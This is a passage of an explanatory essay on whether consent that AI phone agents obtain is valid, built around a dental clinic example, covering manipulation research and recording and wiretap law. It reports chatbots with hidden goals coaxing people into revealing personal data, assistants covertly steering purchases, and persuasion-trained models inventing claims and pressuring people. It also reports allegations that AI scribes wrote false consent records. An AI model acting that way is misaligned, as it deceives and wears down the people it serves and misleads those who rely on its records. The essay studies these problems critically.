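In all these experiments the persuader argued openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) also tested hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for daily use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero on that question. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly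 persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The hidden version failed partly because the chatbot said little about basic income. Four in ten people never had a conversation in which it mentioned the subject, and its mentions were short. But people who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than those who had fewer.

This result is somewhat reassuring about secret influence on elections, but less so about consent, because an agent that phones for permission can raise the subject itself. A consent call resembles the open conversation that moved people by 21 points. It moved them even though they noticed the attempt, rating that chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them.

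Still, none of these people gave permission for anything, and it is easier to change your mind about basic income in a survey than to agree to have a tooth drilled.

### Giving away information and choosing books

Two experiments come closer to consent because their chatbots tried to get something from people. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of four chatbots. One was an ordinary assistant. The other three were meant to collect personal details: one asked for them outright, one gave useful help first, and one did the same while being sympathetic and friendly. Participants learned the study's purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

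More than 90 per cent of people who talked to a data-seeking chatbot gave it some personal information. Only 24 per cent gave any on a form that asked for similar details in return for a more personalised chat. The two blunter chatbots collected the most, but people noticed what the chatbots were doing. One participant felt "like I was being interrogated", and many gave false or incomplete answers. The friendly chatbot collected less than the blunter two but significantly more than the ordinary assistant. People trusted it as much as they trusted the ordinary assistant and were no more likely to say they had lied to it.

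*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could get people to disclose specific kinds of information, such as details of their finances or health. The 84 participants, mostly Chinese university students, each had nine conversations. Every chatbot had a hidden goal, but only some used psychological tactics to pursue it. Those that used the tactics obtained the kind of information they were targeting in 61.7 per cent of conversations, compared with 20.2 per cent for those that didn't, though the paper also gives a baseline of 32.7 per cent. A version that adapted its tactics to each person succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time.

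People rated that adaptive chatbot about as trustworthy as the one without tactics. From these ratings and people's comments, the researchers concluded that participants hadn't noticed the manipulation. One participant said it was hard to refuse the chatbot because it seemed so enthusiastic. In another conversation, a participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot gave up. Settling on a rule before a conversation may protect people better than being vigilant during it.

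These people gave their details freely and without being threatened, but they thought the chatbot was asking in order to help them, when its purpose was to collect the information. This failure of disclosure would make their consent doubtful even if the chatbots had been curt. The chatbots' friendliness made matters worse by removing the suspicion that led other participants to protect themselves.

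Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested persuasion on a real shopping choice. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. They varied how people shopped and how strongly the system promoted the sponsored books.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
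|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| AI assistant that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| AI assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI assistant told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Moving from a search page to a chat had little effect by itself on how many people chose a sponsored book. Telling the assistant to persuade nearly tripled the share who did, and only 22.3 per cent of the people in that group reported any bias. The labels did not significantly reduce the effect, which suggests that disclosure alone may not fix the problem. A clinic whose agent announced "I'm going to try to persuade you" would be more honest, but almost as many patients might still agree.

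*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why people miss this kind of steering. It studies dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as hiding the button for refusing on a website. The researchers showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one containing a dark pattern. Participants readily spotted intrusive questions and obvious sales talk, but often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for ordinary helpfulness.

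### How readily people say yes to anyone

High rates of agreement with an AI should be compared with a human baseline, because people agree to a surprising amount when another person simply asks. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Vanessa Bohns (2019) asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over so that an experimenter could search the phones in another room. Of the 103 people in the first experiment, 100 did so. Most people in a separate group, who only imagined the request, thought that a reasonable person would refuse. Those who actually faced the request felt less free to refuse than the others expected to feel.

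In a second experiment, telling people that they could refuse made no significant difference to how many handed over their phones or how free they felt.

So an AI agent that gets a yes from 97 per cent of patients may have done nothing that a polite human researcher couldn't do. A neutral script may still put pressure on patients, even if it includes the sentence "You can say no." Judges, regulators and the people who write call scripts will probably underestimate how hard it is to refuse because, like the group that only imagined the request, they aren't the ones being asked.

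These experiments did not test whether people would hand a phone to software. Many people would find it easier to refuse or hang up on a machine, because it has no feelings to hurt. But one study participant found it hard to refuse an enthusiastic chatbot, which may be a sign that agents become harder to refuse as they become more personable.

### How an agent learns to press

An AI agent can learn to manipulate patients without anyone at the clinic writing a manipulative script. Suppose the vendor improves its agent by reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and rewards it when a patient says yes. The agent's wording varies slightly from call to call. On some calls it asks again after a refusal, and a few of those patients give in, so training makes it a little more likely to ask again. Training may also reinforce sounding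 disappointed, or mentioning the vendor halfway through a long sentence, if patients agree more often when the agent does so. After thousands of calls, the agent does all of these things routinely.

If an AI agent is rewarded for every yes, it gets the same reward from a patient who gave up as from one who understood the request and liked the idea, so it can learn to wear patients down. A clinic that never trains a model makes the same mistake, though more slowly, if it tries fifty scripts and keeps the one that gets the most yeses.

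In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in simulated trials, with a fixed set of evidence from historical London cases. Another model played the juror, and the reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after it. They also began to use more coercive language, urging the juror to change its belief, though nobody had asked them to invent claims or be coercive.

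Training a model to persuade can make it only slightly more deceptive. In El and Zou (2025), *Moloch's Bargain*, models learnt to write sales pitches from the choices of simulated shoppers. One trained model beat its original version in about 56 per cent of contests, and real people preferred its pitches at about the same rate. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more in every thousand. But the models misrepresented products even though their instructions told them to stay truthful, so a clinic can't rely on a line in the prompt that says "Do not pressure patients."

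Changing the reward is more promising. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining guidance about acceptable tactics with penalties for bad ones. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a charity-donation agent whose reward also accounted for people changing their minds. Simulated donors went back on their agreement less often as a result. A clinic could likewise reward its agent only for consents that patients still stand by a week later. The clinic would have to make it easy to withdraw consent, because otherwise the agent could earn the same reward by discouraging patients from cancelling.

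### What 250 extra yeses prove

Suppose the clinic randomly assigns 2,000 patients to hear one of two scripts for the training request, with 1,000 hearing a neutral script and 1,000 hearing one the vendor has optimised. In this invented example, 400 patients agree after hearing the neutral script and 650 agree after hearing the optimised one.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so at least 250 of the 650 yeses (38 per cent) depended on the script.

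The true number could be as high as 600, if all 350 people who refused after the optimised script would have agreed after the neutral one. In that case, only 50 people would have agreed after both. The clinic cannot tell from the experiment which patients these are.

The 250 extra consents from the optimised script aren't necessarily invalid. All decisions depend on what people hear, and calling one script neutral doesn't make it the right standard for judging the other. If the optimised script mentions that the vendor deletes recordings after thirty days, and many patients refused the neutral script because they thought strangers would keep their recordings forever, then the extra consents are better informed than the refusals they replaced.

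An AI can also get more people to say yes by serving them better. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues on a large retail platform, where a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3 per cent. Customers did not return more goods or give worse ratings, which makes it unlikely that the chatbot had tricked them.

The clinic needs to know more than the number of yeses to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose it compares two optimised scripts, one that adds the fact about deletion and one that asks up to three times. Both get 650 yeses. The next day, a receptionist rings everyone who agreed, explains the request plainly and asks whether they still want to go ahead.

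| | Neutral script | Adds a fact | Asks three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed and confirmed the next day | 360 | 610 | 380 |
| Agreed but changed their mind | 40 | 40 | 270 |
| Refused on the first call | 600 | 350 | 350 |

The script that adds a fact gained 250 yeses without increasing the number of people who changed their minds. The script that asks three times gained only 20 yeses that lasted. A change of mind alone does not show that the first yes was invalid, since people sometimes regret decisions they made freely, as 40 did even after the neutral script. But the most plausible explanation for the other 230 changes of mind is that the repeated asking had worn people down.

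The clinic should also look at what the optimised script added or left out, and at how many patients said no before they said yes. If the extra yeses came mostly from people who were elderly, in pain or answering late at night, that would suggest the script exploited a weakness. The clinic could also tell patients exactly how the script had influenced them and see who still agreed. Salvi and colleagues did this with their book buyers, who could keep the book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept the book. Once the buyers learned which books were sponsored and what the assistant had been doing, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the assistant had tried to persuade. Most of those who wanted the book still wanted it, which is decent evidence that their choices were their own.

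The script alone also doesn't show that a patient's consent was invalid. Shen and colleagues found no correlation between automated ratings of how manipulative a conversation was and how much people's beliefs changed. Although the clinic treated them badly, the 400 or so patients who would have agreed anyway probably gave valid consent to the training, because the agent's attempts to make them feel guilty made no difference to their decision.

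Consent is invalid when the person would not have agreed without the influence and the influence worked by bypassing her judgement or wearing her down. Contract law has a similar test for undue influence, in which a court looks for unfair persuasion that produced the agreement. The clinic in this example cannot tell which patients meet both conditions. If it learns that its script worked by wearing people down, it should ask all 650 patients again, plainly and only once, before the vendor uses any of the recordings.

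### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union prohibits some AI manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
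- someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Because the ban includes the words "or effect", regulators need not show that anyone set out to distort people's behaviour. This matters for agents that learn by themselves to pressure people. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (2025) accept that a system can use manipulative techniques it picked up in training even if no person intended it to, although the word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require intent. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

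If the dental clinic were in the EU, its experiment with the two scripts would be strong evidence on the third condition. The fourth, significant harm, would be much harder to satisfy. Drilling a healthy tooth because an agent frightened the patient into it could well count as significant harm, but adding one more voice to a training set would be difficult to describe that way. Under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban therefore covers only the worst cases, and an agent can comply with it and still fail to obtain valid consent.

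Other laws cover milder steering. Under several US states' privacy laws, agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over the design of its Prime sign-up pages.

### Salespeople persuade too

A clinic might object that this holds AI to an unfair standard. Car dealers flatter, charity workers appeal to emotion, and receptionists ask "Are you sure?", yet we don't usually think the people they persuade failed to consent. The clinic could ask why the same words should invalidate consent when an AI agent says them.

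The same words should be judged the same way whether a person or an AI agent says them. If a guilt trip from a receptionist would leave a patient's consent valid, it doesn't invalidate that consent merely because software delivers it. But an AI agent is seldom in quite the same position as a receptionist. Defenders of a stricter standard usually point out that it can talk to many people at once, tailor what it says, and persist without tiring.

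Scale is the weakest of these replies if the question is whether a particular patient consented. Her consent is no less valid if the agent had the same conversation with 10,000 other people that week. Scale is a good reason for regulators to pay attention, since one bad script can do as much damage as thousands of pushy employees. It also changes what the clinic knows. A receptionist has only a vague idea of which phrases work, but a clinic that has tested its script on 2,000 patients knows that hundreds of them agreed because of the wording, so it can't claim to be as innocent as a receptionist who was just being friendly.

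Tailoring matters more in principle, because an agent that adapts to each person can look for that person's weaknesses. The evidence that it works is mixed. The adaptive chatbot in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did better than one that picked its tactics at random, 73.3 per cent against 56.8. But Shen and colleagues note that tailored political messages have not reliably outperformed good generic ones, and the AI that beat the debaters seems to have won through the sheer amount of information it gave. Human sellers also tailor what they say, and a good one can read a customer's face, but an agent might have the patient's records, including a note that she is anxious about needles.

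The strongest reason to treat an AI agent's persuasion differently from a person's is that the agent doesn't tire. We tolerate persistent salespeople partly because their persistence has limits. They get bored or embarrassed, their shift ends, or another customer walks in. A receptionist who has heard "no" twice usually finds it awkward to ask a third time, and that awkwardness protects the patient even though no law requires the receptionist to stop. An agent can ask a fifth time in the same pleasant voice and call again the next day. The clinic can restore this limit by having the agent ask once, correct any misunderstanding, and treat the next "no" as final.

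## What consent does an AI agent need to record a conversation?

The dental agent first asks for permission to record the call. In much of the United States, the clinic could record it without asking, but in California it has to ask. Even then, the patient's agreement may not be enough if she doesn't know that the vendor is also listening.

### One party or everyone

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting phone calls and other communications, and victims can sue. It exempts people who take part in the conversation and anyone who has prior consent from one of them. Under this rule, called one-party consent, a clinic that talks to a patient can record her, or let its vendor record her, without telling her. The exemption doesn't cover someone who intercepts a conversation to commit a crime or a tort, such as blackmail.

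Some states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require all-party consent, meaning everyone in the conversation must agree to the recording. A clinic can't necessarily avoid this rule by calling from another state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Georgia, where only one party has to consent, recorded calls with clients in California. The California Supreme Court held that they had to follow California's rule from then on.

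That rule comes from the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. Three of its sections matter for AI agents.

| Section | What it prohibits without everyone's consent | Can a participant break it? |
|---|---|---|
| 631 | Tapping a phone line, learning what is in a communication while it is in transit, or using what one learned that way | Only by helping an outsider |
| 632 | Using a device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential conversation, in person or by phone | Yes |
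| 632.7 | Recording calls between certain kinds of phone, confidential or not | Yes |

A conversation is confidential if someone in it can reasonably expect that nobody is overhearing or recording it, even if the subject isn't intimate. When a customer sued over a recorded pizza order, the defendant argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". The judge let the claim proceed because the customer had also given her name, address and credit card details. A call about a filling and a $240 charge should easily count as confidential.

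People can sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) explains. A clinic that unlawfully recorded 1,000 calls could owe $5 million.

### Staying on the line

Most people who hear a recording notice keep talking without explicitly agreeing, and courts usually treat this as implied consent. In *Kearney*, the court explained that a business doesn't break California's rule if it tells everyone at the start of the call that it is recording, because anyone who objects can hang up. In *Griggs-Ryan v. Smith* (1990), a federal appeals court similarly held that a tenant had consented when he took a call on his landlady's line after she had told him that she recorded all incoming calls.

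A clear notice may also mean that the call isn't confidential under Section 632, which excludes conversations in which people can reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them.

What counts as notice is less clear. In *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), a lender's 18-second call to a cordless phone included a beep three seconds in. The trial judge thought the man who answered had consented by staying on the line after the beep. The California Supreme Court ruled only that section 632.7 applies to participants as well as eavesdroppers, and sent the case back without deciding whether he had consented. A beep seems a poor basis for consent, since many people don't know what it means.

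Implied consent depends on a convention, known to most callers, that staying on the line after hearing "we record our calls" means accepting the recording. The convention works less well for a patient in pain who needs the clinic to answer, because she has heard the notice but can't easily refuse by hanging up.

If a clinic's agent asks "May I record this call?", the clinic can't treat staying on the line as consent. The question implies that the call can continue either way, so a patient who ignores it and starts talking about her tooth hasn't agreed to be recorded. The agent has to ask again or leave the call unrecorded.

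### Is the vendor a tape recorder or an eavesdropper?

Under section 631, a participant in a conversation can't be liable for eavesdropping on it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this rule in June 2025 when it rejected a claim that Papa John's had eavesdropped on visitors to its website, according to Bloomberg Law's *Papa John's Takes Ninth Circuit Win in 'Session Replay' Lawsuit* (2025). The dental clinic is a participant in its calls, but the vendor whose software monitors them may not be.

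Courts start from two California cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and later played the tape to others. He hadn't broken section 631, because each person on a call knows the other is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in secretly on a call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband had a claim, because repeating a conversation afterwards is different from letting an unannounced listener, whether a person or a machine, hear it live.

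Federal judges have developed two tests for whether an AI vendor is more like the tape recorder or the secret listener. Under the extension test, a vendor is an extension of its client unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. *Graham v. Noom* (2021) took this approach to software that replayed visitors' clicks and keystrokes for the website's owner. Under the capability test, set out in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a vendor is a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

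*Javier* supports the capability test with the wording of section 631. One clause prohibits learning the contents of a communication, and another prohibits using them. If a vendor violated the first clause only when it used the contents, the second would be redundant. *Javier* also notes that the court in *Ribas* never asked what the secret listener meant to do with what they heard.

In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, the clearest test of the difference, the plaintiffs allege that Google transcribed and analysed their calls to companies such as Verizon and Home Depot without telling them. These companies used a Google product that either talks to callers itself or assists human staff. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint but let the plaintiffs amend it, and in February 2025 it allowed the amended complaint to proceed. According to Goodwin's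 *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), Google had argued that it only supplied a tool and did not train its AI on the calls. Under the capability test, it doesn't matter whether Google trained its AI on them. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warned vendors that the ability to use calls may be enough for a lawsuit against them to proceed.

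In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Susan Illston of the same federal court applied that test to an AI agent that spoke to the caller itself, and refused to dismiss the claim. Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's in Delano, California. She alleges that, without her knowledge, the call went to servers run by ConverseNow, which supplies AI phone agents to restaurants, and that its agent took her order and card number. The complaint quoted a statement on ConverseNow's website that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations a month.

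ConverseNow also argued that it couldn't be eavesdropping, because it was the one on the phone with Taylor. This argument has some appeal, since no Domino's employee was on the line for ConverseNow to overhear, but Illston rejected it because Taylor had called Domino's and thought that was who she was talking to. So an agent that introduces itself only as "Emma from Park Street Dental" may make its vendor look more like an eavesdropper.

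In November 2025, Hernán Vera, a federal judge in Los Angeles, ruled against Invoca, whose software analyses calls to AT&T. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025) reports that Vera found the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Invoca used the calls for its own purposes. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) adds that he adopted the capability test.

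The choice of test may matter less than these disputes suggest. The plaintiffs in the ConverseNow and Invoca cases alleged that the vendors actually used their calls, so their claims could probably have survived the extension test too. The capability test matters most when a vendor, like Google, denies using the calls.

The capability test is reasonable if the law is meant to let people choose who hears them, because a caller loses that choice as soon as an outsider starts listening, whatever the outsider does next. But the test treats a vendor that has promised not to use recordings much like one that trains on every call. The meaning of "capable" is also unclear. Almost any company that stores audio on its own servers could physically train on it, even if its contract forbids this. If the test ignored such contracts, vendors would have little reason to sign them.

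In all these rulings, the judges had to assume that the allegations were true, but a plaintiff eventually needs evidence. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), a customer lost in the Ninth Circuit over a chat window on the shoe company's website. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm that defends such cases, the evidence showed at most that the vendor could have read the customer's messages, not that it accessed them in transit. A vendor may count as an outsider because it is able to use a conversation, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the vendor read or tried to read it.

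A business such as the dental clinic can be liable along with its vendor, because section 631 also covers anyone who helps an outsider listen. Bloomberg Law's *Vitas Healthcare Lawsuit Advances Over Call-Center Recordings* (2025) describes a claim against a hospice provider for letting Invoca record its callers.

### How some defendants have won

Defendants have won several of these cases, though the three below didn't turn on whether the callers had consented.

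In one lawsuit, Megan Lisota alleged that RingCentral's AI transcribed and analysed her calls to her dentist about appointments without her knowledge. The dentist, Tru Family Dental, used an administrative company, Heartland Dental, which had installed RingCentral's phone system. The system could summarise a conversation, judge the caller's mood and flag a missed chance to book an appointment. Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral, but only under the federal Wiretap Act.

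In January 2026, Judge Lindsay Jenkins of the federal court in Chicago dismissed the claim in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC*. Under the Act, a communications provider doesn't "intercept" a call if it uses its equipment in the ordinary course of its business. Some courts apply this exception to anything that serves a legitimate business purpose, while others require a connection between the listening and the service. Jenkins thought RingCentral met even the stricter test, because it sold an AI-powered phone system that couldn't work without listening. She found that RingCentral's use of calls to train its algorithms was at least "incidental" to the service. Lisota amended her complaint, but Jenkins dismissed it for good on 24 July, Becker's reports in *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*.

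A company could abuse this reasoning by advertising surveillance as part of its product and then calling it ordinary. Lisota argued that the defendants' reading would remove any limit on the exception. Jenkins replied that the facts fell "well within" the existing limit, Busch reports in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. Her January opinion suggests where that limit lies, since she distinguished this case from ones in which companies scanned private messages to target advertising. But she treated improving the vendor's AI as part of running the phone service, though many callers would probably see it as a separate purpose.

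The exception may not protect every AI vendor, because it applies to providers of a communication service. Lisota accepted that RingCentral was one. A vendor that supplies only the talking agent, while another company carries the call, might have to prove that it qualifies.

Such a vendor may have a better federal defence. Jenkins noted that anyone who takes part in a call is a party to it under the Wiretap Act, even if the caller meant to reach someone else. By that reasoning, a company whose agent talks to the caller could argue that it is a party and needs nobody else's consent. Illston rejected much the same argument under California law.

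In *Guerra v. Papa John's*, customers sued under section 632.7 over recordings made at a call centre. In June 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the section covers only five pairings of devices, such as two mobile phones or a mobile phone and a landline. According to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026), she held that there must be a listed device at both ends. The section did not apply because the call centre's staff used computers that made calls over the internet.

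The customers objected that this created a loophole. The loophole would be large for AI agents, which run on servers and don't have a phone of any kind. Beeler answered that the legislature had dealt with internet calling in other laws and could have mentioned it here. Her reading fits the text well, but it doesn't bind other judges or affect sections 631 and 632. Even Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), which welcomes the ruling on behalf of defendants, calls the technical defence a "secondary shield" and recommends a clear notice before any agent or vendor joins the line.

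The plaintiffs in *Lien v. Talkdesk* (February 2025) had called clothing retailers about matters such as store hours and purchases. To sue in federal court, they needed a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. A federal judge in California found the recordings "simply not private or personal enough" to injure them, according to a lawyer's summary that the privacy blogger Dissent (2025) reposted in *Recording of Customer Service Call "Not Private or Personal Enough"*.

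The defence of lack of standing is weaker when callers discuss their health. Lisota had standing even though her complaint mentioned only her name and her inquiries about appointments, because Jenkins thought secret listening resembled a traditional invasion of privacy. A plaintiff who lacks standing can't bring the claim in federal court, but the recording may still be unlawful, and state courts may be less strict about standing.

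### What "this call will be recorded" covers

*Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in July 2026, raises the question of what callers agree to when they hear a recording notice. The plaintiff rang a Chipotle restaurant in California. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) summarises her allegations. She says she heard that the call "will be recorded", and that SoundHound's voice agent then transcribed it live and took her name and card details. She alleges that SoundHound kept this information to improve its AI and shared call data with outside contractors. She argues that the notice did not tell her that another company was receiving her words for its own purposes.

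Thompson sued under all three sections of the California Act in a state court, where standing rules can be less strict. Bleicher and Landis, writing in October 2026, report no ruling.

The notice may well defeat her claim under section 632. A call isn't confidential under that section if the caller could reasonably expect it to be recorded, no matter who holds the recording. Section 632.7 doesn't require the call to be confidential, but it prohibits only recording without consent, and SoundHound could argue that she consented by staying on the line after hearing the notice. SoundHound could also cite *Guerra* and argue that its servers aren't telephones, though a state court needn't follow a federal magistrate judge on California law.

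Section 631 is harder for SoundHound to satisfy. It requires consent to an outsider learning what is said in the call, which is different from consent to recording. The notice Thompson heard is in the passive voice, so it doesn't identify who is recording, and most people would assume it was Chipotle.

SoundHound could reasonably reply that callers don't expect Chipotle to have built its own phone system. Businesses rely on suppliers for storage, transcription and much else, and a notice listing them all would be too long for a phone order. This is a good reply if the supplier only does the restaurant's work, but a much weaker one if the supplier keeps the conversation to improve a product it sells to others, because someone ordering a burrito has no reason to expect that.

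An older federal case supports treating consent as limited in this way. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employee knew that her company monitored sales calls, and her supervisor listened to a personal call in which she discussed a job interview. The appeals court held that her consent to monitoring of sales calls allowed the supervisor to listen to a personal call only long enough to find out what kind of call it was. If consent can be limited to certain calls, it can presumably be limited to certain listeners and purposes too.

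Dougherty's evidence-based account of scope leads to the same conclusion. A caller who stays on the line after hearing "this call will be recorded" gives good evidence that she accepts a recording for the usual reasons, such as settling a dispute about an order, but almost no evidence that she wants to help train a stranger's AI.

A vendor might instead rely on its client's privacy policy. The plaintiffs in *Ambriz* dispute this argument. In August 2026 they opposed Google's motion to dismiss their amended claims, arguing that Google can't derive consent from the policies of the companies they called, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). They have a point, at least about callers who never saw the policy, such as someone who got the number from a pizza box.

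### People who never dealt with the vendor

In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in a California federal court in July 2026, a Florida woman sued over an AI notetaker that belonged to someone else in her meeting. Granola's notetaker captures sound from its user's own microphone and speakers, so no extra participant appears on the screen. The complaint quotes Granola's website as saying "Other people in the room won't know it's there," according to *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026).

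The complaint concedes that Granola can message the other participants, but alleges that users have to turn this feature on. It also alleges that on some plans Granola trains on anonymised meeting data unless the customer opts out, a choice the other participants don't have. Bleicher and Landis report no ruling in this case either.

Under the federal one-party consent rule, the user's agreement would normally be enough. The plaintiff therefore relies on the exception for interception with a criminal or tortious purpose, and argues that breaking California's privacy laws was such a purpose. That argument looks circular if the only wrong is the recording itself. It would end the federal one-party rule wherever a state requires everyone's consent, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended. The plaintiff has a better argument if she can show a separate wrong, such as later misuse of the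 conversation.

Under California's all-party rule, everyone in a conversation must consent to being recorded, so the user's consent isn't enough. Granola allegedly advertised that other participants wouldn't know about its notetaker. If so, it is hard to see how they consented, because staying in a meeting signals agreement only from people who know about the notetaker.

In *Washington v. Sutter Health*, filed in April 2026, patients of two California healthcare organisations sued over Abridge, an AI scribe that records medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes (Hughes, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). The patients allege that they had no clear notice that an AI system would record them or that their words would leave the clinic. They rely on the federal Wiretap Act, the California Invasion of Privacy Act and California's medical confidentiality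 law.

The allegations describe a conversation that almost anyone would consider confidential. The doctor could also have easily asked for consent, because the patient was in the same room. A line in the registration paperwork would be a poor substitute for asking, since patients sign it before they know what they will want to talk about. A patient may also find it hard to refuse a doctor who is about to examine her, so the doctor should make clear that taking notes by hand is no trouble. Records of consent may also be unreliable. In a similar suit, *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, patients allege that AI-written notes included false statements that they had consented.

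People will sometimes join a phone call after the agent has said it is recording. If the dental patient puts the call on speaker and her daughter starts asking about the anaesthetic, the daughter may have missed that notice. In a state that requires every party's consent, the agent should tell her about the recording and ask for her agreement, or stop recording.

### The dental clinic's first request

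If the clinic and its patient are both in a one-party state, the clinic can record the call as a participant. It can also consent to the vendor listening, provided neither the clinic nor the vendor has a criminal or tortious purpose. The patient's answer to "May I record this?" then doesn't affect whether the recording is legal under wiretap law, but it still matters morally. A clinic that asks, hears "no" and records anyway has deceived the patient and may have broken other laws.

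In California, the clinic needs the patient's consent to record the call, and the agent has to get it early. The agent can't hear her answer without processing her voice, so the vendor's software will have picked up her "Hello?" before the agent can ask for anything. Little is at stake in one word, but the agent should explain who is listening before it asks about her tooth, and it shouldn't store any audio until she has agreed.

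Suppose an invented company, Larkfield Voice, runs the agent, and its contract allows it to learn from calls. The clinic could use either of these notices.

| Likely to fail | More likely to hold |
|---|---|
| "This call may be recorded for quality and training purposes." | "I'm an AI assistant calling for Park Street Dental. A separate company, Larkfield Voice, runs me and hears this call as it happens. May we record it, so that the clinic has a record of what we agree? If you'd rather not, I can go on without keeping a recording, or a receptionist can ring you." |

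The short notice might be enough for the clinic's own recording, but it doesn't mention Larkfield, so it doesn't cover it. A patient who hears "training" will probably think it means training receptionists. Farley and Saladrigas, who also advise defendants, warn that such boilerplate may not be enough when a third party is analysing the call live.

The longer notice identifies the listener and gives the patient a real alternative. It leaves out training because that needs its own question. But the capability test makes the two requests hard to separate, because a court may treat Larkfield as an outsider from the start of the call if it could train on the call regardless of the patient's answer. The clinic should therefore insist on a contract and a technical setting that prevent Larkfield from using any call unless the patient has agreed to that use.

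Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, suggests either banning the vendor from using calls to improve its products or announcing that a third party operates the agent. It adds that some courts may require both. The clinic would be wise to do both anyway, since naming Larkfield takes only a few seconds.

If the patient refuses to be recorded, the agent shouldn't keep the audio or a transcript, because a word-for-word transcript would defeat the point of her refusal. It can log that she refused. If she objects to Larkfield hearing her at all, the agent can't continue, and a person has to call her.

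### Recording in Britain and the European Union

In the UK, a participant who records a call isn't intercepting it, because no one outside the conversation has received its contents. Making the contents available to an outsider during the call can be interception, so the question about the vendor arises in the UK too. Regulations from 2018 let businesses record calls on their own systems for certain purposes, such as keeping evidence of a transaction or checking that staff meet standards, if they make reasonable efforts to tell the people who use the system. Training a supplier's AI doesn't obviously fit any of these purposes.

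The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires member states to ban outsiders from recording communications without the consent of the people communicating. Exceptions include some recording of business transactions. National laws can be stricter. In Germany, even a participant can commit a crime by recording someone's private spoken words without authority.

Data protection law also applies to recordings in the UK and the EU. A vendor that handles recordings only on the clinic's instructions is a "processor". If it decides to use them for its own purposes, it becomes a "controller" for that use and needs its own legal basis. This distinction is closer to the extension test than to the capability test, because it depends on what the vendor decides to do with the recordings rather than what it could do with them.

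## Is a yes to an AI enough to permit the use of personal data?

The dental agent's second request is for permission for the vendor, Larkfield Voice, to train its models on the call. If the clinic were in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would govern this request. The UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU. These rules don't require a human to ask for consent, but consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

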